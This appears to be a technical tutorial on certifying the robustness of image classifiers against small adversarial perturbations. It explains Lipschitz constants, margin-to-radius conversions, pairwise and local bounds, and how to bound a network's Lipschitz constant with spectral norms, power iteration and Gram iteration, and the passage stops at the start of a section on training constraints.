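# Lipschitz constants, margins and the logistic loss: how to train and check classifiers with guaranteed robustness

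## What a margin certificate promises

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into classes. A margin certificate gives a distance for a single prediction, with a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input smaller than that distance can alter the predicted class. The distance is computed from two numbers. The first is the winning class's lead in score over the runner-up, which the classifier supplies with every prediction. The second is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the scores can change as the input changes. If the lead is wide and the scores can change only slowly, the input has to move some distance before another class can catch up. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks built around this idea, traces the Lipschitz condition to an 1864 study of Fourier series by Rudolf Lipschitz.

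### Small changes to an image

Neural networks that classify most test images correctly can still misclassify altered copies that look the same to a person. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify a given image. They found a change that was hard to see for every network and image they tried. They named the altered images adversarial examples, and the change itself is called an adversarial perturbation. Such perturbations rarely arise by chance. On handwritten digits, with pixel brightness from 0 to 1, perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits barely readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

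We therefore learn little about the worst case from tests with random noise, and nothing about untried attacks from tests with known ones. A guarantee has to cover every possible change up to some size, usually measured by Euclidean distance. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The distance between two such images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers.

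Image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, but researchers usually rescale it to run from 0 to 1, so radii in this field appear as fractions of 255. The most common radius for CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or about 0.141. A change of that size could move one colour value by 36 steps, 36 values by 6 steps each, or all 3,072 values by about two-thirds of a step. Brightening the whole picture by one step is a change of about 55/255, which is outside that radius. A guarantee at 36/255 therefore covers small, precisely aimed changes but not a change of lighting, a rotation or a crop.

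The target of 36/255 comes from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), which starts from a limit of 2/255 on the change in each single value and looks for a Euclidean radius that encloses roughly the same volume. It multiplies 2/255 by √(d/π), where d is the number of input values. This gives 36/255 with d = 1,024, the number of pixels, but would give about 62/255 with all 3,072 colour values. The target is a slightly accidental convention that makes results comparable, and nobody derived it from what people can see.

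### Scores, probabilities and the loss

A classifier computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the largest logit. The output margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, so it is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. With only two classes, a single score f(x) is enough. Its sign gives the predicted class, and with the true label y written as +1 or −1, the output margin is y f(x).

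Training needs an error measure that changes smoothly under small adjustments, so the standard method first turns logits into probabilities. For two classes it uses the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps a score of 0 to 0.5, a score of 2 to 0.88 and a score of −2 to 0.12. For more classes it uses the softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class.

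Suppose a network gives a photograph the logits 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship. Their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 23.8, so the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the photograph shows a cat, the output margin is 2 and the cross-entropy loss is 0.17. If it shows a dog, the margin is −2 and the loss is 2.17. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) write the same loss using only differences between logits. For the cat, this gives ln(1 + e^(−2) + e^(−3)), which again equals 0.17. Minimising cross-entropy therefore pushes the correct logit as far above the others as possible.

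If we multiply every logit by ten, the margin grows from 2 to 20, the probability of "cat" rounds to 1 and the loss falls almost to zero. But every image keeps the same class, and an attacker needs exactly the same change to the image to alter it. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) bases much of its analysis on this invariance. A large margin or a confident probability is evidence of robustness only if we also know how fast the logits can change as the image changes.

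### The Lipschitz constant

For the straight line f(x) = 3x + 1, changing x by 0.2 changes f by 0.6. This ratio is 3 from any starting point, so the function's Lipschitz constant is its slope, 3. On a curve the slope varies, and the steepest point determines the constant. The logistic function is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, so that is its Lipschitz constant. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove this value and point out that earlier literature gave 1. The older figure is a valid upper bound, and using it only makes the certified distance shorter than necessary, whereas using a constant that is too small would make the guarantee false.

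With several inputs, the change in a function also depends on the direction of the step. Let f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. A step of length 1 changes f by 3 along the first axis and by 4 along the second. The largest change from a step of this length is 5, in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a step at right angles to that direction does not change f. The maximum of 5 is √(3² + 4²), the length of the gradient (the list of slopes along each input). For a curved function, the gradient varies from place to place, and the Lipschitz constant is its greatest length anywhere.

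The general definition covers all these cases. The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(z)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − z‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and z, where the double bars stand for Euclidean length. If f produces a list of logits, the left side is the Euclidean distance between two such lists. As Brau and colleagues note, the definition can apply only to the scores. The predicted class itself jumps when an input crosses from one class's region to another's, and a function that jumps has no Lipschitz constant.

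### Margins, radius and certified accuracy

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for first place. The input margin is the distance from an input to that boundary, and it is what we want to know when we are concerned about perturbations. It is easy to find for the linear function above. At the point (2, 1), the score is 5 and the Lipschitz constant is 5, so the boundary is exactly 5/5 = 1 away.

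Nobody has an efficient way to compute a deep network's input margin, but we can bound it from both sides. A successful attack gives an upper bound, since the boundary is at most as far away as the image that crossed it. The certified radius gives a lower bound, which comes from dividing the output margin by the Lipschitz constant (|f(x)|/L in the two-class case). Brau and colleagues plot how two networks behave around one CIFAR-10 photograph. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, had an output margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to an output margin of only about a third of a logit.

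A model's certified accuracy at radius ε is the fraction of test inputs that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports a CIFAR-10 model that classifies 92.7% of test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 81.7% at radius 36/255. At three times that radius, its certified accuracy is 55.8%, so a certified accuracy can't be interpreted without its radius. The model classifies another 11% of images correctly but without a guarantee at 36/255. Some of these images may have an adversarial example within that distance, while others may have a certified radius smaller than their true input margin. True robust accuracy therefore lies between certified accuracy and the accuracy that survives the best available attack.

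### Stable predictions and correct ones

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. If a network classifies a dog as a cat by a large margin, the certificate guarantees that it will also classify every nearby image as a cat. In the extreme case, a program that always answers "cat" has an unlimited certified radius for every input, but its certified accuracy on the ten equal classes of CIFAR-10 is 10% at any radius. Certifying correctness would require knowing the right answer when the classifier is used, and Brau and colleagues see no current method that comes close.

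Robustness and certifiability also don't always go together. Training heavily on distorted images may produce a network that is hard to fool, although nobody can prove that it is. For a linear classifier, an exact formula gives an input's distance to the boundary, but if the training data lie close to that boundary, the resulting radii are tiny. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) calls a certification method sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust, and vacuous if it certifies no input at all. A method can easily be both, so soundness alone does not make it useful.

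### Other routes to robustness

Adversarial training, formal verification and randomised smoothing address the same problem with different guarantees and drawbacks. In adversarial training, developers generate attacks while the network learns and train it to resist them. This often works well, but a prediction that survives shows only that a specific attack failed, and stronger attacks have broken many defences tested this way. Formal verification analyses the robustness of a finished network as a problem in logic or optimisation. A complete verifier settles every case, but the task is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation, so no known method stays fast in every case as networks grow. Faster verifiers sometimes return no answer. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and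 Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight robustness radius for this method without assumptions about the underlying network, and reached 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The method needs many samples. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023), Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. A Lipschitz certificate is deterministic and needs one pass through the network, plus a check that takes milliseconds by Murray's account, though the proof usually assumes exact arithmetic and real computers round. Its main drawback is its effect on the model. The developer has to control the Lipschitz constant during training, and Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Models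 with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, name reduced accuracy as the limitation of such classifiers.

### Where the approach came from

The paper that named adversarial examples also introduced the Lipschitz constant to the subject. In it, Szegedy and colleagues reasoned that if each layer of a network can enlarge a change by at most some factor, the whole network can enlarge it by at most the product of those factors. For AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, they listed eight factors between 2.75 and 11, which multiply to about 790,000. With a constant that large, a lead of ten logits certifies a radius of roughly 0.00001. They noted that "large bounds do not automatically translate into existence of adversarial examples", whereas small ones rule such examples out.

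Hein and Andriushchenko gave the first guarantees for individual inputs. They bounded how fast the difference between two logits could change in the neighbourhood of an input. They avoided a single constant for the whole input space because, they argued, an ideal robust classifier has nearly flat scores over large regions with steep transitions in between, and a global constant reflects only the steep parts. Their local bounds were up to eight times smaller than global ones, but they derived them only for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, because the computation grows rapidly with depth.

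*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) returned to the global constant and made it practical. Earlier global certificates had been smaller than one step of pixel brightness even for small networks. Tsuzuku and colleagues tightened the bounds on individual layers, found a way to recompute the overall bound with little computation during training, and trained the network to make its leads large relative to that bound. Steep transitions are also less of a concern for networks trained this way. Béthune and colleagues proved that, under a mild technical condition, any two-class classifier has a score function with Lipschitz constant 1 that makes the same decisions and has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. Such a score has no steep zone to inflate the global constant. The proof shows that the function exists, but not whether training will find it.

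Anyone who builds or evaluates such a classifier faces the same tasks in roughly the same order. They have to convert distances between inputs into leads between logits and back. They need a close upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. They have to train with a loss that encourages a lead of the right size. For the logistic loss, the lead it encourages depends on the loss's scale. Then they measure certified accuracy at a stated radius and check that the certificates hold for the code and arithmetic that actually run. Errors in early tasks affect later ones, so an underestimated Lipschitz constant inflates every radius computed from it.

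## Converting between input distance and output margin

The Lipschitz condition limits how much the scores can change when the input moves a given distance. We can therefore use the scores at an input to calculate a distance the input can move without changing the prediction. We can also start from the input's distance to the decision boundary and calculate the largest margin that a classifier with constant L could have at that input.

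### Two classes

Suppose that f(x) is positive, so the predicted class is +1, and let z be any input with a score of zero or less. Between x and z the score falls by at least f(x), and the Lipschitz condition limits that fall to L times the distance:

f(x) ≤ f(x) − f(z) ≤ L · ‖x − z‖.

So z is at least f(x)/L away from x. The same argument with the signs reversed covers negative scores. The prediction therefore cannot change within a distance of |f(x)|/L from x, which is the certified radius. For example, a score of 0.6 and a Lipschitz constant of 3 give a radius of 0.2. The proof holds whatever the network's layers or training, as long as L is at least the network's true Lipschitz constant.

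### Several classes and the factor √2

With more classes, f produces a list of logits, and L limits the Euclidean length of the change in the whole list. If an attacker moves the input by δ, the list can change by at most L‖δ‖. Suppose that the winning logit falls by a and a rival's logit rises by b. The lead shrinks by a + b, while the list changes by at least √(a² + b²). Since (a + b)² is never more than 2(a² + b²), we get

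lead lost ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²) ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖.

In the worst case, the winner's logit falls by as much as the rival's rises, and the other logits don't change. The certified radius is therefore the lead divided by √2 L. Tsuzuku and colleagues derive the factor √2 in the same way. The guarantee covers only input changes smaller than this radius, because the two classes may tie at exactly that distance.

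If the logits are 3.1, 2.3 and −0.4 and L is 2, the lead is 0.8 and the radius is 0.8/(1.414 × 2) = 0.283. This is just above a target radius of 72/255, which is 0.282.

In general we cannot drop the √2. Consider a classifier with a single input x and logits Lx/√2 and −Lx/√2, whose vector of logits has Lipschitz constant L. At x = 1 the logits differ by √2 L, so the formula gives a radius of 1, which is exactly the distance to the tie at x = 0. Without the √2, the formula would give a radius of about 1.41, which is too large.

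The right factor also depends on what L measures. If L limits each logit separately, the winning logit can fall by L‖δ‖ while the rival rises by the same amount, so the radius is the lead divided by 2L. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses this version for classifiers built from image-generating models. In the worked example, it would give a radius of 0.2, which is less than 72/255. Anyone taking a constant from a paper or a program therefore has to check whether it applies to the whole list of logits or to each logit separately.

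### Pairwise constants

The constant of the whole list also counts changes that do no harm, such as all logits rising together. We get a tighter certificate by looking at one pair of logits at a time. For the winning class c and a rival j, the difference f_c − f_j is a single score that reaches zero when the two classes tie. The two-class argument applies to it, with the pairwise constant L_cj in place of L. The certified radius is the smallest value of

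(f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L_cj

over all rivals j. The √2 argument shows that L_cj never exceeds √2 L, so this radius is at least as large as the one from the single constant.

In the worked example, suppose the pairwise constant is 1.6 for the first and second classes and 2.5 for the first and third. The input must then move at least 0.8/1.6 = 0.5 to reach the second class and at least 3.5/2.5 = 1.4 to reach the third, so the radius rises from 0.283 to 0.5. We have to check every rival class because the runner-up in score does not always have the smallest bound. If the constant for the first and second classes were 0.5, the bound for the second class would be 1.6, and the radius would be 1.4, the bound for the third.

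Pairwise constants are easy to compute when the last layer of the network is linear. Such a layer computes every class's logit from the same features, using a separate weight vector for each class. If the earlier layers together have Lipschitz constant L_sub, then L_cj is at most L_sub · ‖w_c − w_j‖, where w_c and w_j are the weight vectors of classes c and j. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this version in their experiments. It requires one constant for the earlier layers and the norm of one weight difference for each pair of classes, which makes 45 norms for ten classes.

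The pairwise radius can be much larger than the radius from the single-constant formula. If we add 10x₁ to all three logits of the example, where x₁ is the first input value, every prediction and every lead stays the same, so the pairwise radius is still 0.5. But the Lipschitz constant of the list of logits rises from 2 to at least 15, and the radius from the single-constant formula falls below 0.04.

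### Linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, the pairwise certificate equals the true distance to the boundary between the two classes. Each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so the difference f_c − f_j has the same gradient, w_c − w_j, everywhere. Moving the input directly against that gradient shrinks the lead of class c over class j by ‖w_c − w_j‖ per unit of distance, so the lead reaches zero after exactly (f_c(x) − f_j(x))/‖w_c − w_j‖. The input margin is the smallest of these distances over all other classes j, and Hein and Andriushchenko note that their bound is exact in this case.

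The single-constant formula can underestimate the distance to the decision boundary even here. Suppose a classifier has input coordinates x₁ and x₂ and logits x₁, −x₁ and x₂. At the point (1, 0), the logits are 1, −1 and 0. The nearest tie is with the third class at (0.5, 0.5), a distance of 0.707, and the pairwise formula gives the same distance. The vector of logits has Lipschitz constant √2, so the single-constant formula gives 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5.

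Both formulas also allow the input to move anywhere, although pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. The nearest tie may lie outside that range. If so, the nearest valid image with a different prediction is further away than the calculated distance, and the certificate still holds but is smaller than it could be. Hein and Andriushchenko show how to include the limits on pixel values.

### Other ways of measuring distance

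Euclidean distance is one of a family of distances based on p-norms. The p-norm of a list of changes is the p-th root of the sum of their absolute values, each raised to the power p. With p = 2 this is Euclidean length, and with p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute changes. As p grows without limit, the p-norm approaches the largest absolute change, known as the max norm.

Suppose that we measure changes in both inputs and logits with the same p-norm. To close a lead D by an even split, the attacker has to change two logits by D/2 each, so

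2 · (D/2)^p ≤ (L‖δ‖)^p, which gives D ≤ 2^(1−1/p) · L‖δ‖.

*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) proves that no other split closes a larger lead. The exponent 1 − 1/p is usually written as 1/q, where q is the conjugate exponent of p, so the certified radius is the lead divided by 2^(1/q) L. The factor 2^(1/q) is 1 for p = 1, √2 for Euclidean distance (p = 2) and 2 for the max norm (p = ∞).

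This factor is easy to get wrong. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) gives the condition for robustness within max-norm distance ε as a margin above Kε/2, where K is the Lipschitz constant. The correct condition is a margin above 2Kε, four times as much. A classifier with one input x and logits x and −x shows the error. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and at x = 1 its margin is 2 and the nearest tie is at distance 1. The correct condition certifies every radius below 1, but the printed one would certify every radius below 4. Anil, Lucas and Grosse also co-wrote the later paper by Li and colleagues, which has the right factor.

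### Local constants

Hein and Andriushchenko avoid a global constant by bounding the slope of f_c − f_j only within a chosen distance R of the input. If that local bound is L_R, the certified radius is the smaller of R and (f_c(x) − f_j(x))/L_R. The radius is capped at R because the slope may exceed L_R further out.

A larger R raises the cap on the certified distance, but it can also raise the local bound, because the larger neighbourhood may contain steeper places. Suppose that the lead is 0.8 and the local bound is 1.0 for R = 0.5, 1.1 for R = 0.7 and 1.4 for R = 1. The certified distances are then 0.5, 0.7 and 0.57. The cap limits the first two, and the local bound limits the third. The theorem allows us to take the best R, which is 0.7 among these three. The local bound must be recalculated for every input, while a global constant needs computing only once for a finished network.

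Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much a local constant would help. For an ordinary small image classifier, they compared the certified radius with the size of the smallest successful attack they found, and split the gap into three factors. The computed upper bound on L was about 39.9 times the steepest slope a search found anywhere. Replacing this global slope with a local one gained a factor of only 1.13. The remaining factor, between the local estimate and the attack, was 1.82. These figures are rough because a search can miss the steepest point, but they suggest that the loose upper bound accounts for most of the gap. Hein and Andriushchenko's larger gain, a factor of up to eight, came from comparing one computed bound with another.

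Training that took the Lipschitz bound into account reduced the three factors to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15. The median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, slightly more than 0.97, the median size of the attacks that had fooled the ordinary network. Using a local constant would gain little for a network trained this way.

### From distance to margin

The same inequality also limits the scores. Let d be the distance from x to the decision boundary, and let z be the nearest boundary point, where the two-class score is zero. Then

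|f(x)| = |f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L · d.

With several classes, the lead is at most √2 L d. This limit holds for any training method. If an image lies 0.1 from the boundary and L is 1, its two-class score is at most 0.1, so training with a loss that targets a score of 1 cannot reach that target for this image unless the boundary moves.

Two correctly classified images of different classes can both have a certified radius of ε only if they are at least 2ε apart. Suppose that x belongs to class +1 and has a score of at least m, while z belongs to class −1 and has a score of at most −m. Their scores differ by at least 2m, so x and z must be at least 2m/L apart. Béthune and colleagues use this step for L = 1. A certified radius of ε requires m = Lε, which makes the minimum distance 2ε. For the common target of ε = 36/255, this distance is 72/255, or about 0.282.

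If all points of the two classes are at least 2ε apart, a suitable score always exists. Write d₊(x) for the distance from x to the nearest point of class +1 and d₋(x) for the distance to the nearest point of class −1, and define

f(x) = L · (d₋(x) − d₊(x)) / 2.

We first check that this score f has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. By the triangle inequality, d₊(z) ≤ ‖x − z‖ + d₊(x). The same holds with x and z exchanged, and for d₋. Each distance therefore changes by at most ‖x − z‖ between the two inputs, so their difference changes by at most 2‖x − z‖, and f by at most L‖x − z‖.

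At a point of class +1, d₊ is zero and d₋ is at least 2ε, so f is at least Lε. At a point of class −1, f is at most −Lε for the same reason. So f has the correct sign at every point, with an output margin of at least Lε. This certifies a radius of at least ε, whatever the value of L.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove this with L = 1/ε, so that the margin is 1. They also cover several classes by choosing the class nearest to the input, which amounts to making each class's logit minus its distance. At any data point the top logit leads by at least 2ε, and the difference between any two logits has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, so the pairwise certificate is at least ε. With ten classes, however, all the distances can grow together, so the full list of logits may have a constant as high as √10, and the single-constant formula would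 then guarantee only 0.45ε.

### How far apart the classes of real images lie

Yang and colleagues measured the separation in four image collections by finding, for each image, the closest training image with a different label. They used the max norm, so a distance of 0.2 means at least one value differs by 0.2 and none by more. The table gives the smallest distances they found, next to the attack sizes researchers usually test in the same norm.

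| Collection | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet classes) | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

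With a few exceptions, the smallest distance in every row is more than twice the attack size, as the construction requires. The SVHN training figure excludes three of 73,257 images: a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. The exceptions in Restricted ImageNet are three duplicate pairs and two noisy images. No classifier can give two identical images different labels, so duplicates with conflicting labels slightly lower the highest certified accuracy any classifier can reach.

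The Euclidean distance between two images is never smaller than their max-norm distance, so CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart in Euclidean distance. The Euclidean target of 36/255 requires 0.282, so these figures alone don't show that the images are far enough apart, though they probably are. Two images that differ by 0.212 in one value could lie within 0.282 of each other only if their other 3,071 values differed by less than one brightness step on average (as a root mean square), which is very unlikely for two separate photographs.

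We also cannot infer much about new images from the separation in a collection. When built from the training images, the distance-based score assigns each input the label of its nearest training image. It is perfectly accurate on the training set, with the promised radius, but new images may well lie nearest to a training image of the wrong class. Yang and colleagues say that their measurements do not establish perfect accuracy and robustness for the underlying distribution of images. The measurements remove one possible obstacle, that the classes are too close together, but do not show whether a Lipschitz limit reduces accuracy in practice.

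### Signed distance functions

The distance-based score guarantees a radius of ε, but it can badly underestimate larger distances to the boundary. If class +1 is at position 0 on a line and class −1 is at position 1, with L = 1, the boundary is at 0.5. At position −3, the distances to the two classes are 3 and 4, so the score is 0.5 and certifies a radius of 0.5, although the boundary is 3.5 away. The score 0.5 − x has the same boundary and Lipschitz constant, but it certifies the full 3.5.

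The second score is a signed distance function. Its absolute value is the distance to the decision boundary, and its sign gives the predicted class. Its Lipschitz constant is 1. For two points on the same side of the boundary, this follows from the earlier argument about distances to a set. For points on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to the boundary add up to no more than the distance between them. The certificate |f(x)|/1 therefore equals the input margin. No other score with the same boundary can certify more, because a valid certificate never exceeds the true distance.

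Béthune and colleagues use this function to prove that an equivalent score with Lipschitz constant 1 exists for two-class classifiers. Wherever the function's gradient exists, it points directly towards or away from the nearest boundary point. An attacker can therefore reach the boundary in a single step of length |f(x)|, and no smaller change would reach it.

Nobody can write down the signed distance function of the ideal image classifier, because the ideal boundary is unknown. When a boundary is known, a network can learn a close approximation of its signed distance function. Béthune and colleagues trained a network with Lipschitz constant 1 on the signed distance to a jagged snowflake curve, sampled at 160,000 points, to show that a Lipschitz limit does not force the boundary to be smooth. In a trained image classifier, a gradient shorter than L between the input and the boundary suggests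 that the certified radius is smaller than it could be, because the score grows more slowly than the rate L used in the certificate. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to keep the gradient length at 1 for this reason.

With several classes, Béthune and colleagues give the winning class a logit equal to the distance to the boundary and every other class a logit of zero. The vector of logits has Lipschitz constant 1, so the √2 formula certifies only 71% of the true distance. By the argument about crossing the boundary, each difference between two logits also has constant 1, so the pairwise formula certifies the full distance.

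### Rescaling the logits

If we multiply all logits by a positive number k, every lead and every Lipschitz constant, whether global, local or pairwise, is also multiplied by k, so k cancels in every formula above. Multiplying the logits of the worked example by ten gives 31, 23 and −4, with L = 20. The lead is now 8, and the radius is 8/(1.414 × 20) = 0.283, as before.

We therefore need both the output margin and L to judge how robust a prediction is. Dividing the logits of any network with a finite Lipschitz constant by that constant gives a network with constant 1 and the same decision boundary. Béthune and colleagues even trained a network with constant 1 to reproduce random labels on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with 99.96% accuracy.

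The same cancellation applies to temperature scaling, in which a developer divides all logits of a trained network by one number so that its probabilities better match how often it is right. This doesn't change the predictions, and it doesn't change the certified radii as long as the certifying program uses the Lipschitz constant L of the rescaled logits. If a developer divides the logits by 0.5 and the program keeps the old L, every reported radius doubles and the guarantee is no longer valid.

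Unlike a rescaling of this kind, converting logits to probabilities can limit the radius. The lead between two probabilities can never exceed 1, so if each probability has constant L, the radius can never exceed 1/(2L), however clear the image is. For the classifier that Chen and colleagues analysed, this kept every radius below 0.39, and the average was 0.156. Tsuzuku and colleagues compute certificates from the logits, before any final softmax layer.

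## Getting an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant

Every certificate needs an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Nobody can compute the exact constant for a network of useful size, so developers bound each layer separately, multiply the bounds, and train the network in a way that keeps the product close to the true value.

### Why the exact constant is out of reach

Most image classifiers alternate linear layers with activations. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights and adds a constant vector. An activation applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The most common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The input space therefore splits into regions, within each of which the same ReLUs output zero and the whole network multiplies its input by one matrix and adds a constant vector. The network's Lipschitz constant is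 the largest factor by which any region's matrix can lengthen a vector. This maximum is hard to compute because there can be so many regions. A single layer of d ReLUs has up to 2^d patterns of zero and nonzero outputs.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that finding the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two linear layers with ReLUs between them. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, with three layers, even approximating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard, because a crude estimate would still have to distinguish a constant of zero from a positive one. The problem is hard for deep networks even when they have a single input. Each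 layer can fold the input range in half, so n folds produce 2^n linear pieces, and *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) rules out efficient approximation within a factor of 22/21 for such networks. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) shows that the problem is also hard for networks that can represent only convex functions.

These results concern the worst case, and the exact constant can be computed for very small networks. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) splits the input space into smaller and smaller regions and discards any region whose upper bound is below a slope already found. For a network with 11 inputs and two hidden layers of 12 ReLUs, the computation took 37 seconds. With 24 ReLUs in each hidden layer, it had not finished after 12 hours.

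### Multiplying the layers' constants

Suppose that layer g follows layer f, and that their Lipschitz constants are L_g and L_f. Applying the Lipschitz condition twice gives

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(z))‖ ≤ L_g · ‖f(x) − f(z)‖ ≤ L_g · L_f · ‖x − z‖.

The constant of the combination is therefore at most the product L_g · L_f, and the same step extends to any number of layers. ReLU and most other activations have a constant of 1. The constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix W lengthens any vector. (The added constant vector cancels when we subtract two outputs.) For a network with K linear layers, this gives

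L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖.

The product of the layers' spectral norms is always a valid upper bound, but it can be too large. For example, the absolute value |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to the pair (x, −x), which is √2 times as long as x, so its spectral norm is √2. The second layer adds the two numbers, and its spectral norm is also √2. The product is therefore 2, twice the true constant. The second layer stretches a change by √2 only when both of its inputs change equally in the same direction. This never happens here, because the first layer's two outputs always move in opposite directions and the ReLUs set at least one of them to zero. Giving the two branches different weights cannot bring the product below 2.

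The same misalignment occurs between the layers of larger networks, and the errors multiply. Scaman and Virmaux analysed an idealised case in which each matrix has one dominant, random direction. Each activation layer then passes on only about 1/π of the stretch counted in the product, so with five linear layers the product is too large by a factor of about 100. The overestimate is smaller in trained networks. In the six small networks for which Splittgerber obtained both the product and the exact constant on real data, the product was 1.3 to 3.4 times too large.

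LipSDP, a widely used method, can give a tighter bound by solving an optimisation problem over matrices for the whole network at once. For one of the six networks it gave 11.22, where the exact constant was 11.21 and the layerwise product was 14.27. But it took 31 seconds for a network with 32 hidden units, and training requires a new bound after every update. In another case the solver failed to converge and returned 5,895, below the true constant of 10,802, which would have led to false certificates. Splittgerber expects the layerwise product to remain one of the most common choices during training because it takes so little computation.

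### Computing a spectral norm from below and from above

Power iteration, the standard way to compute a spectral norm, starts with a random vector u. The program multiplies u by W and then by the transpose Wᵀ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round turns u further towards the direction that W stretches most, and the estimate is the length of Wu. For a matrix that stretches by 3 along one axis and by 2 along the other, starting halfway between the axes gives successive estimates of 2.55, 2.86, 2.97 and 2.99. Each estimate is the amount that W stretches one particular vector, so it can never exceed the true norm, and a certificate that relies on it can overstate the classifier's robustness.

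Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries of W. This also equals √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), where the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the matrix's stretch factors along its perpendicular main directions. The largest, σ₁, is the spectral norm, so the Frobenius norm cannot be smaller. Replacing W by WᵀW squares every singular value, which makes the largest more dominant. After t − 1 such replacements, taking the Frobenius norm and undoing the squaring gives

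(σ₁^(2^t) + σ₂^(2^t) + …)^(1/2^t),

which is still at least σ₁. For the matrix above, the bounds are 3.61, 3.14, 3.01 and 3.0003. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, introduced the method and compared the two. Gram iteration reached the limit of numerical precision in fewer than 12 rounds, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. Repeated squaring soon produces numbers too large for the computer, so the program has to rescale the matrix in each round and restore the scale at the end. If it omits the last step, the result is no longer an upper bound.

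Convolutional layers, which slide a small set of weights across the image, have huge matrices. For a 32 × 32 image with 64 channels in and out, the matrix is 65,536 × 65,536. Power iteration doesn't need to form this matrix because it only applies the layer forwards and backwards, which Scaman and Virmaux do with the automatic differentiation built into training software. Gram iteration needs an explicit matrix, but if the convolution wraps around at the edges of the image, a Fourier transform splits the large matrix into 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64, and the layer's norm is the largest of their norms. Most networks surround the image with zeros instead. The wrap-around calculation still gives an upper bound for them if we enlarge the image by the width of the zero border, so that nothing wraps onto real pixels.

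A rough estimate is enough during training. Losch and colleagues run five rounds of power iteration per training step and keep the vector u for the next step, since the weights barely change between steps. After each pass through the training data, they continue iterating until successive estimates differ by less than 10⁻⁹, and they use the resulting norms for testing. A final Gram iteration would add a bound that is never below the true norm.

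### Soft and hard constraints

A bound computed after ordinary training is usually too large to certify anything useful. Shrinking the weights afterwards doesn't help, because it shrinks the top class's lead over the others along with the bound. The bound therefore has to be constrained during training.

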